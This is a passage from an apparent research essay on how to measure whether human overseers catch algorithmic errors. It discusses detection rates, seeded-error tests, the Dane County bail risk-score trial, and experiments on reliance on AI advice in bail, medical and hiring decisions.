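According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, simple measures of accuracy often confound sensitivity with response bias. The distinction also applies to whole organisations. Mumpower and McClelland (2014), in *A signal detection theory analysis of racial and ethnic disproportionality*, used it to separate the accuracy of American child welfare services from their tendency to raise too many or too few alarms.

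An overseer can only be as sensitive to errors as her evidence allows. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, argue that users often have no independent way to verify an output, and they propose telling users when the system is unreliable in a specific case. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers also need authority, skill and a feasible way to intervene. If a caseworker recognises an error but lacks permission to correct it, the records look the same as if she had never noticed it.

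### Why unfair outputs are harder to detect

Somebody has to choose a standard before an output can be judged unfair, whereas the accuracy of a diagnosis depends on whether the patient has the disease. Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate this with a hiring example from Langer and colleagues. A provider tells its customers that the system's selections are fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the most successful group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the system selects four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's standard.

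But the overseer may still consider the process fair. The four men might be the best candidates, and one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. The overseer doesn't have to accept the provider's standard, because she is supposed to protect the candidates' legal rights, and EU discrimination law has so far relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics. Two overseers could understand the numbers equally well and still disagree about whether anything needs correcting.

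Unfairness between groups also can't be seen in a single case. Someone who reviews one application at a time could have good reasons to approve each of the system's decisions and never see that it is rejecting more women. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat group fairness as something to monitor over many decisions.

People may also change their standard as the stakes change. In *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026), greater harm had a large effect on how readily people called an outcome discriminatory but only a small effect on how well they could tell which outcomes were discriminatory.

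### Indicators that say little about whether oversight works

An agency has to know which outputs were wrong before it can calculate *h* and *f*. It can calculate the override rate without knowing this, so it may be tempted to use that rate instead. But the same override rate can go with very different accuracy. The overseer in the example overrides 140 of 1,000 outputs, or 14%. If she chose the 140 at random, she would on average correct 14 errors and reverse 126 correct outputs, and accuracy would fall to 78.8%. If she caught all 100 errors and reversed only 40 correct outputs, accuracy would rise to 96%.

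A very low rate is just as ambiguous, since the overseer may be approving everything without reading it, or the algorithm may almost always be right. Only a rate of zero is clear evidence, and it shows that the overseer changed none of the outputs.

The agreement rate is 100% minus the previous measure, so it has the same defect. It also doesn't distinguish a doctor who followed the AI from one who would have made the same diagnosis without it.

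Review time is more useful, but mainly for showing that oversight failed. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. If an official approves a 40-page file in three seconds, she has not read it. If she takes 20 minutes, she may have spent some of that time on something else, or she may have read the file carefully and still been unable to see the error.

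Surveys of trust measure an attitude, but oversight depends on what people do in particular cases. A doctor can trust a system highly and still reject its bad advice, or distrust it and follow that advice because she has no time to do anything else. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reports recent evidence that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. In the experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 while the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero.

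A stop button shows only that somebody could stop the system. In their paper on compliance tests, Langer and colleagues give it as an example of what an auditor's checklist might include, and warn that auditors who use checklists may assume compliance without ensuring that oversight is effective.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

To study how people use AI advice, researchers often ask participants to answer a question, then show them the advice and let them revise. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures, neither of which shows whether people were right to change their answers. The *switch fraction* is how often people change their answer to match the AI's. The *weight of advice* is how far they move towards the AI's answer when answers are numerical. If a caseworker estimates a risk at 40%, sees an AI score of 60% and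 settles on 50%, she has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5.

Newer studies therefore try to measure appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. One measure, *relative AI reliance*, is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Another, *relative self-reliance*, is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports the corresponding failures as under-reliance and over-reliance.

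These numbers can make oversight look better than it is. Suppose the AI makes 100 errors. Before seeing its advice, the overseer gives the same wrong answer in 40 of those cases and the right answer in the other 60. After seeing the advice, she keeps her right answer in 50 of the 60. Her relative self-reliance is 83%, but her detection rate is only 50%, because relative self-reliance leaves out the 40 mistakes she shared with the AI. It is a good way to find out whether people abandon correct answers after seeing the AI's advice, but in medicine the shared mistakes also leave patients with the wrong diagnosis.

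The measures also require people to give a first answer before they see the advice, whereas the Allegheny caseworkers see the score before they decide. Asking for a first answer may itself change how people treat the advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used this sequential design. Twenty also used novices instead of people with relevant expertise. The studies defined appropriate reliance differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

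Judging each decision by its outcome also makes the result depend partly on luck. If a system is right 99% of the time and nothing about a case looks unusual, following its advice is sensible, but it still counts as over-reliance if the advice turns out to be wrong. An overseer who rejects the advice on a whim and happens to be right counts as relying appropriately. Luck should even out over many cases, but it may not if the sample contains few errors.

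### When nobody agrees on the right answer

All these calculations require somebody to know which outputs were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier note that courts have no independent standard for this, because the only way to assess the outcome of a legal procedure is another legal procedure. An appeal court can overturn a sentence, but no independent test can show which court was right. Fairness raises a similar problem, because it has several definitions and a system cannot satisfy them all at once.

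An evaluator can still measure how often overseers catch undisputed errors, such as a score based on another family's records. If overseers miss these, there is little reason to trust them with harder cases, but catching them doesn't show that they can judge whether a sentence is too harsh. The evaluator could also compare the overseers' decisions with an expert panel's, but the experts may disagree or make the same mistake as the overseers.

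Consistency is easier to check than correctness because the evaluator doesn't need to know the right answer. Suppose officials approve an application when the system recommends approval and reject an identical one when it recommends rejection. If only one decision is right, they got one of the two wrong. If either would have been acceptable, the system's recommendation determined a choice that the law left to the official.

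## How can an assumption about oversight be tested?

Suppose a county wants to know whether its caseworkers correct a risk score's mistakes. It could run an experiment, compare this year's decisions with last year's, or search its records for overrides. These methods differ in cost and realism, but what the county learns depends most on the comparison it makes.

### The comparison decides the question

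*Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, separates three questions about risk scores: how well a score predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and how it changes the judge's decisions. Oversight rules raise a fourth question: whether the judge's decisions are better than decisions based on the score alone. A study can answer one of these questions without answering the others.

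| Comparison | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with the score and staff without it | Whether the score improves staff decisions | Whether staff correct the score's mistakes |
| Staff with the score and the score alone | Whether supervision improves on the algorithm | Whether the agency would do better with no algorithm |
| Staff who see correct scores and staff who see faulty ones | How often staff override each kind | Whether staff would have made the same mistakes unaided |
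| Staff with one safeguard and staff with another | Which safeguard works better | Whether either is better than none |

The gap in the third row is easy to overlook. If caseworkers follow 40% of faulty scores, automation bias looks strong. But if caseworkers who never see a score make the same mistake in 30% of those cases, the score accounts for only ten of the 40 percentage points. To find this out, a study needs a group that works without the algorithm.

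### Planting mistakes in a test

A seeded error is a mistake that researchers deliberately put into a test to see whether the overseer catches it. In a simple laboratory study, they might take 100 old case files on which experts agree, attach a wrong score to ten of them, and ask volunteers to decide every case. A better method is to show each file with a correct score to half the volunteers and with a wrong score to the other half. If researchers assign the versions at random, a consistent difference between the two groups' decisions must come from the score.

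Because the researchers know which outputs are wrong, they can calculate both the detection rate and the false override rate. No family is harmed when a volunteer misses an error. But the researchers also choose how difficult the errors are, which partly determines the result. Most people will notice a score based on another family's records, but far fewer will notice one that gives slightly too much weight to an old complaint. The safest choice is therefore to plant mistakes the algorithm has actually made.

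Laboratory tasks also differ greatly from the actual job. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026) complain that research on oversight is either largely conceptual or relies on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. The volunteers are also usually novices, as they were in most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

Researchers can give the same test to practising caseworkers, but it's hard to predict whether they will do better or worse than novices. An experienced caseworker may see at once that a score doesn't fit the family, but she may also have approved thousands of scores and got into the habit of doing it quickly. Researchers therefore can't simply raise the novices' detection rate to account for expertise. These studies are small because practitioners are expensive and hard to recruit, and participants still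 take the test in a quiet room with nothing else to do.

A simulation of the full workflow includes the phone calls, deadlines and agency software missing from simpler experiments. Langer and colleagues suggest having overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, step in when they should and choose the right decisions to override. This method suits the study of autonomous vehicle operators particularly well, because their job includes long stretches in which nothing happens, and a ten-minute task leaves these out. But a realistic shift takes hours and yields few errors per person, and participants know that nobody will get hurt.

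### Studying real decisions

In a randomised field trial, officials make real decisions on cases randomly assigned to include the algorithm's output or a new safeguard. This avoids the doubts about artificial tasks. However, an agency can hardly give deliberately false scores to a judge who is deciding whether to jail someone, so these trials usually compare officials working with and without an algorithm, and have to wait for it to make mistakes on its own.

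Many agencies will find it easier to compare results before and after a change, but they seldom change one thing at a time. Dane County, Wisconsin, adopted a risk score for arrested people in 2017 as part of a larger package, which *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes. The county had recently cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48. It began sending text messages to remind people of court dates and stopped requiring drug tests of everyone it released. If more people had turned up for trial the next year, a before-and-after comparison could not have shown whether the score or the text messages caused the increase.

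If researchers compare offices that use an algorithm with offices that don't, changes that affect every office won't distort the result. But the offices that adopt first may have better managers or worse backlogs, and those differences can look like effects of the algorithm. The comparison is more convincing if the agency introduces the algorithm office by office in random order.

Decision logs are the easiest evidence to collect, since most software already records the algorithm's output, the official's decision and the time. They cover thousands of cases, and because they were recorded before the study began, the study can't have changed how officials behaved. However, they rarely show which outputs were wrong, and they never show what the official would have decided without the algorithm.

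Logs and trials also share a problem that statisticians call selective labels, which means that some outcomes are visible only for certain decisions. If a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime outside. An evaluator who looks only at released people can find the judge's mistaken releases but not the mistaken detentions. Seeded errors avoid this problem because the researchers know the right answer in advance.

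Airports combine seeded errors with real work. Software called threat image projection occasionally adds a fictional gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener has made her decision, a message on the screen reveals whether the threat was fictional. The airport can then measure how often she catches these added threats on an ordinary working day. She is checking bags rather than an algorithm, but an agency could add false outputs to an overseer's queue in the same way.

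An organisation could test oversight by planting false outputs only where somebody can withdraw them in time. A fictional gun on an airport screener's display delays a passenger for a few seconds. A benefits office could plant an unjustified refusal and stop the letter before it goes out, but nobody can take back an error planted in a moving car. Planting errors also changes the work being tested. The screener sees more threats than she otherwise would and gets feedback on each one, so her results may get worse if the airport ends the programme.

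### How many errors does a test need?

Seeding errors is more practical than waiting for natural ones. If an algorithm is wrong in 1% of cases, an evaluator needs about 10,000 cases to collect 100 natural errors. A caseworker who decides 20 cases a day would take 500 working days to get through them, and somebody would then have to recheck all 10,000 to find the 100 errors.

But seeding doesn't make small tests precise. Suppose overseers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, or 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), about 7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 46% to 74%. Researchers couldn't tell from this result whether a vendor was right to promise that staff would catch half the errors. Narrowing the interval to five points on either side would take about 370 seeded errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new safeguard raises the rate from 60% to 70%, researchers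 would need about 350 seeded errors in each group.

These figures are right only if every error is an independent test, which isn't the case when the same few people judge them all. Suppose five caseworkers judge ten errors each, and differences between caseworkers account for a fifth of the variation in what gets caught. The 50 errors then contain about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 37% to 83%. If one caseworker judges all 50, the result applies only to that caseworker.

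Measuring the false override rate also takes a large sample. If an algorithm is right 99% of the time, an overseer who catches 60% of its errors improves accuracy only if she reverses fewer than about 0.6% of its correct outputs. Even if she reversed none in the test, she would have to review about 500 correct outputs before the evaluator could be 95% confident that her rate was that low. A test with 50 errors and 50 correct outputs would therefore be too small, however well she did.

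### Why a test full of errors flatters overseers

A test in which half the outputs are wrong is quick to run, but it can underestimate how often people miss errors that are rare in practice. People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

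Wolfe and other colleagues later traced the effect to response bias, in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). When targets were rare, people could still tell them from other objects about as well, but were less willing to report one. A test full of errors therefore makes overseers look both better at catching mistakes and more prone to reversing correct outputs than they are on the job.

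The distortion could be large. The overseers described earlier were all equally able to recognise errors, but the eager one corrected 70% of them and reversed 22% of correct outputs, while the reluctant one corrected 15% and reversed 1%. The same person could behave like the eager overseer in a test with many errors and like the reluctant one at work.

Experience does not remove the effect, according to a study of breast cancer screening (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*). Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

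None of these studies involved an algorithm's mistakes, and searching an image differs from noticing that a score doesn't fit a family, so the effect on caseworkers could be smaller or larger. Until someone measures it, a detection rate from a test with many errors is best treated as an optimistic estimate. The hospital study also offers a practical compromise, which is to plant errors slowly over several months. If one case in 50 contained a planted error, collecting 50 of these errors would take 2,500 cases, a quarter of the number needed to find 100 natural errors.

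### The Dane County trial

Dane County tested its new risk score in a randomised trial, so it did not have to rely on a before-and-after comparison. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) say they believe it was the first real-world trial of how an algorithmic risk score affects judges' decisions in criminal cases.

Soon after an arrest, a court commissioner (called the judge in the published analyses) holds a hearing that typically lasts three to seven minutes. The commissioner decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no money up front, or require cash bail. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history but not race or sex. On a scale of one to six, it rates the risk that the person will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also flags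 a raised risk of violent crime. A separate formula turns these ratings into a recommendation, which the commissioner may ignore.

The researchers randomised cases, not judges or arrested people, so somebody arrested twice could have one hearing with the score and another without it. Staff printed the score and the recommendation for the commissioner and both lawyers only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors couldn't choose which cases got a score. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the early analyses cover 1,891 people from its first year.

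Imai and colleagues found that the score had little overall effect on the commissioner's decisions. He granted signature bonds in 705 of 943 cases without the score and 705 of 948 cases with it. The researchers also saw hints that the score made him more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men.

Some of his decisions changed even though the totals were equal. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared his decisions with the recommendations, including those he never saw. He agreed with 70% of the recommendations when they were hidden and 76% when he could read them. A decision log can therefore be misleading. He went against 24% of the recommendations he saw, which looks like vigorous supervision, but he would probably have disagreed with about 30% if he had ignored them.

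To find out whether the score made the commissioner's decisions more accurate, the researchers counted two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who then misbehaved, and cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. The second kind can't be observed, because nobody knows how a person who got cash bail would have behaved without it. This is the problem of selective labels, and random assignment gets around it. The two groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond, so if the commissioner gives signature bonds to more of them in one group, he must be imposing needless cash bail on fewer.

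The 2020 figures for new crimes show how this works. Per 1,000 cases, the commissioner gave signature bonds to 524 people who committed no new crime when he didn't have the score, and to 531 when he did. That implies about seven fewer cases of needless bail, though nobody can tell which cases they were. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell from 224 to 213. The total is roughly 18 fewer errors per 1,000, but a simple 95% interval runs from about 90 fewer to 55 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who adjusted for the details of each case, found no significant improvement on any of their measures either. They call their estimates relatively precise, but with an interval as wide as the simple one, a benefit that a court would care about could go undetected.

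The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results the score could have produced by itself. They lacked outcomes only for people for whom the score recommended a signature bond but the commissioner set cash bail, which happened in fewer than one case in ten. Even with this uncertainty, the score alone would have imposed more needless bail than the commissioner did, particularly on non-white people. The researchers then varied the harm of needless bail from a hundredth of the harm of a mistaken release to a hundred times as much, and could not show at any point in that range that the score alone was preferable. They got a similar result when they gave the same information to Llama 3, a language model from 2024.

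The commissioner did about as well with the score as without it, and he was better than the score at sparing people needless bail. This is a failure for a county deciding whether to buy the score, but a success, at least in this courtroom, for a court that allows scores because judges can correct them. But he succeeded mostly by deciding much as he would have without the score.

One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of the cases, so the trial provides much more evidence about him than about judges in general. He also told the researchers that he had become better at guessing what a missing printout would have shown. That would make the two groups look more alike than they should.

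The method also assumes that the printout affects people's behaviour only through the bail decision, which could be false for two reasons. The commissioner usually mentioned the score aloud in front of the arrested person. Also, when he ordered supervision without setting its level, the pretrial office followed the printout in one group and its own judgment in the other. Ben-Michael and colleagues leave supervision out of their analysis.

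*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final results from all 30 months of the trial. The score changed decisions modestly. Among people rated five out of six for risk of new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the commissioner had the score and 58% when he did not. But 28% of people in the group with the score were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

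Griffin and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The score may not have separated high-risk people from low-risk ones well in Dane County. Bail may also have made little difference, since they estimate that it could change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If so, even a perfect judge with a perfect score would have prevented few crimes, and a trial that measured only crime could not show how well judges oversaw the score.

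Before anyone had results, the researchers asked Hanson what he would say if the score turned out to have no effect. He said he would be "astonished". He called the score "the best tool I have" and believed it improved his decisions. Without the trial, the county could have relied on his opinion.

### Will the result hold outside the test?

A well-run study can still mislead if overseers later work under different conditions, such as different incentives. A laboratory can pay a bonus for each right answer and treat following a bad score the same as overriding a good one. At work, a caseworker who follows a bad score can blame the software, but if she overrides a good one, she has to defend the decision by herself. She may therefore defer to the software more at work than in the test. An agency could reproduce some of this pressure by making test participants justify their overrides to a supervisor.

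People also tend to try harder when they know someone is watching. In Dane County, researchers sometimes sat next to the commissioner, and a staff member often brought up the score if a hearing was about to end without anyone mentioning it. Another county that bought the same software might just leave the printout on the desk. Seeding errors into live work reduces this problem, because overseers don't know which cases are tests and can't stay on their best behaviour for months.

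A short experiment may overestimate or underestimate how well people oversee an algorithm after long service. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites evidence that people get better at identifying reliable information when they learn the right answer after each case, and that feedback can help them judge the accuracy of their own decisions and of the AI's advice. A short experiment that gives such feedback may therefore overestimate how well caseworkers perform, because they often never hear how a closed case turned out. If the experiment gives no feedback, it may underestimate the performance of a radiologist who gets biopsy results every week. Neither kind of experiment shows whether overseers stop checking the system's output after a year in which it has almost always been right.

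Even a good test result can go out of date. Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test, for example after a software update or a change of staff. They also warn that findings may not transfer from one setting to another and that testing everywhere would take a lot of money and expertise. They suggest using checklists first and testing only where the checklist leaves doubt. That would save money, but an agency with inattentive staff might still complete the checklist and so never run the test.

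Researchers can also mislead themselves by trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked. This is easy to do in studies of oversight, because researchers can measure reliance in many ways and compare many groups of people. If a safeguard has no effect and researchers run 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result. Preregistration limits this by having them publish their main measure and planned analysis before they see the data. Preregistration matters most when the researchers work for the vendor, or for an agency that needs its overseers to pass.

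## In experiments, do people catch an algorithm's mistakes?

People catch some of an algorithm's mistakes, but when the algorithm is better at the task than the people supervising it, their overrides tend to do more harm than good. The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which reviewed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. Participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much like an overseer who approves decisions one at a time.

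The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as accuracy or quality. To pool them, the researchers divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction, giving Hedges' *g*. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39).

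### Telling the two failures apart

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people sometimes rely on AI too much and sometimes too little. Comparing an overseer's performance with that of the algorithm alone and the human alone helps to separate these failures. An overseer who accepted every output would do exactly as well as the algorithm. If an overseer does worse than the algorithm, her overrides must have introduced more errors than they corrected, and automation bias can't be the reason. If she does worse than she would have without the algorithm, its advice has probably led her away from right answers, which is automation bias.

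The doctors and students in the experiment by Schlicker and colleagues failed these tests in both ways, rejecting good advice while the AI was reliable and following bad advice once it began to fail.

In the pooled experiments, the result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone where the AI was better, but 0.46 better than people alone where people were better. The losses in decision tasks therefore come mainly from people rejecting the advice of a better system.

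Two results show the contrast well because the researchers used the same interface and participant pool, and equally accurate AI systems, for both tasks. Participants saw each case with the AI's prediction, and sometimes a description of how accurate the AI was on that type of case.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
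| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people were barely better than a coin toss, and their overrides lowered accuracy by four percentage points. With the birds, people supervised the AI very well, though they were not specialists in AI. The AI got 27 of every 100 pictures wrong, but only ten of the final answers were wrong, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors, or 63%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the machine.

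Supervision did worst when the algorithm was better at the task than the people checking it, which fits Bainbridge's warning about asking people to check such a machine. The results are more encouraging when competent people supervise a mediocre algorithm. They don't prove that relative skill causes the difference, since the tasks at which people beat the AI may differ from the others in other ways.

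The kind of task also mattered. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did better by 0.19, but with only 34 results the interval was wide, from a loss of 0.09 to a gain of 0.48. Oversight rules mostly concern decisions, and they have the person review the machine's whole answer, as most of the experiments did. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is too few to show whether that works better.

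*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, describes a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which people working with an AI did no better than the AI alone on cases unlike its training data, across three difficult tasks. Lawmakers clearly expect overseers to help in such cases, and a defender of oversight could argue that these cases, rather than average performance, are the reason to have an overseer.

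We can't predict from these results what will happen in a particular office, because they varied enormously and chance accounts for only about 2% of that variation. The researchers also chose the tasks, so the studies may not resemble the places where people actually supervise algorithms. Publication bias is a smaller worry, because journals would presumably favour studies in which people and AI did well together, which would make the true average worse than the published one.

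### What the newer synthesis changes

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their review for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they gave nearly all of the work to AI agents, which find papers, decide which ones qualify, extract the numbers and rerun the analysis as new studies appear. The 26 October 2026 release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review.

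The pattern is the same as in the 2024 review. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone (0.45 to 0.61), but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (0.18 to 0.52). The shortfall looks larger than it was then, but the intervals overlap, and it shrinks to 0.20 without eight experiments that the researchers flagged as outliers. It is safe to conclude that the shortfall isn't limited to the older systems that dominated the first review.

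That conclusion depends on a small part of the evidence. Of the 451 experiments that compared people with and without AI, only 54 provided a comparison with the AI alone, which is needed to tell whether a supervisor adds anything. Many of the experiments also measured speed or creative quality, which have little to do with catching errors.

The new analysis adds two findings. People and AI did better together when they divided the work than when they didn't. The earlier review's three experiments were too few to establish this. Paid online workers also gained less from AI than other participants did. If that holds up, experiments on online workers may underestimate what professionals gain from AI, though gaining from AI is not the same as supervising it well. The researchers treat both findings as ideas to test in new experiments, because they compared many features of the studies without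 correcting for the number of comparisons.

An automated review also needs somebody to check it. Vaccaro and colleagues examined 30 papers at each of three stages as what they call a sanity check. A second AI, from a different family of models, agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked. This is reassuring about these numbers, but the researchers point out that different models may make similar errors. The second AI may therefore miss the first one's mistakes, just as a second person checking faces may be fooled by the same faces as the first.

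### Rejecting good advice: defendants and loans

The average effects don't show how people treat the advice, so it helps to look at single experiments. An early one, *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), resembles the bail decisions in Dane County. It recruited 554 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each participant read 25 short profiles of real defendants whom courts had released before trial, and estimated, in steps of ten percentage points, the chance that each defendant would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw the estimate of an algorithm that the researchers had built to be about as accurate as those American courts use.

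Because the courts had released all of these defendants, the researchers knew what each one had gone on to do. They scored each estimate as

1 − (estimate − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the person was rearrested or missed court and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 50% earns 0.75 either way, a confident right answer earns close to 1, and a confident wrong one earns close to 0. Participants earned more for higher scores, so it paid to report what they really believed.

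| | Average score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People who saw the algorithm's estimate | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Algorithm alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The false positive rate is the share of well-behaved defendants whom people or the algorithm rated as likely to misbehave, with 50% as the cut-off. Seeing the algorithm's estimate helped people on both measures, but they would have done better to copy it. Participants departed from the estimate in 59% of their predictions, and on average their changes made it worse. About 64% of participants scored below the algorithm and 24% scored above it.

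Participants also had little idea how well they were doing, and the more confident they were, the worse they tended to score. Their opinions of the algorithm's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their own 25 defendants. This second finding is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it may seem, because 25 uncertain outcomes are too few to judge a forecaster by, even for someone who learns them all.

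Later that year, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen repeated the test with 1,156 new participants and added 732 who estimated whether borrowers would repay their loans. Each participant judged 40 cases. They also tried several ways of presenting the algorithm, such as explaining its estimate or asking for a first opinion before showing it. Participants did reliably better than people working alone in all but one of these versions. But they did not adjust how much they relied on the algorithm to how well it performed in any version, even when they learned the outcome after every case.

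These results may not carry over fully to a courtroom, because the participants were not judges and the task was hard for them. About 32% of the defendants in the second experiment were rearrested or missed court, so somebody who answered 30% every time, without reading any profile, would have scored about 0.78, slightly above the participants' average of 0.77. The participants also had almost no information that the algorithm lacked, since the profiles contained the facts it had used plus the defendant's race and gender. An overseer in that position has little to add, and most of her overrides can only be noise. A bail commissioner sees the defendant and hears from two lawyers, which may be why the one in Dane County was better than the risk score at avoiding needless bail. Green and Chen's results are therefore best read as a warning about overseers who have no information of their own,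 which includes many people who review a file on a screen.

### Following bad advice: doctors and a wrong label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors recruited online would catch an algorithm's mistakes when they could see the evidence for themselves. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. A label, supposedly from an AI, classified each patient as highly sensitive or less sensitive to an experimental drug. The doctor decided whether to give the drug, then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless, since the drug had the same effect on both groups.

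In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The right answer was the difference between the two recovery rates, so 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Patients given the drug | Rated effectiveness | Right answer |
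|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 70 | 50 |
| Drug works, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Drug useless, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 68 | 0 |
| Drug useless, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47 | 0 |

The doctors followed the label in both experiments and still believed it after 60 patients. When the drug worked, they withheld it from about ten more of the 30 "less sensitive" patients than of the 30 "highly sensitive" ones, which would mean about five fewer recoveries. The doctors' general attitudes to AI did not predict how closely they followed the label, and neither did how reliable they thought it was. An agency therefore couldn't have used a questionnaire about trust to identify the doctors most likely to follow the label.

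Following the label also made it harder to see that the label was wrong. A doctor who gave the drug to 89% of her "highly sensitive" patients left only about three of the 30 untreated, so she had almost no one to compare the treated patients with. She left about 13 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, and for that group the average rating was almost exactly right. This is a form of the selective labels problem, which a benefits office would also have if it investigated only the people a score flagged.

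But a lack of comparisons can't explain everything. In the second experiment, doctors left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated. They could see about 70% of these untreated patients recover, yet on average they still rated the drug as nearly half effective. Vinas and colleagues think this is a common illusion about cause and effect, which is strongest when most patients get better anyway. They had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public, so medical training does not seem to protect against it, at least in this task.

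The experiment was unfair to the doctors in some ways. They had no medical history or symptoms to compare with the label, and nobody told them that the system might be unreliable. In a hospital, a doctor could reasonably assume that somebody had tested such a system before installing it. The experiment also had no group with accurate labels, so it could not measure a false override rate.

Other evidence suggests that experience with a bad system isn't enough. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers reported from their own experiment that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds. They also listed cases in which oversight had worked, such as operators who intervened when an autonomous car was getting into danger. Those operators had an advantage over the doctors because they could see the road for themselves.

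### Overseeing a discriminatory system

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, ran the largest test so far of whether overseers correct discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

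The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood for doing a job. They also received a sum of money that then tripled, and chose how much of it to give back, which stood for repaying a loan. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. They saw each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

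About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got recommendations from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The rest got recommendations from a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, and warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

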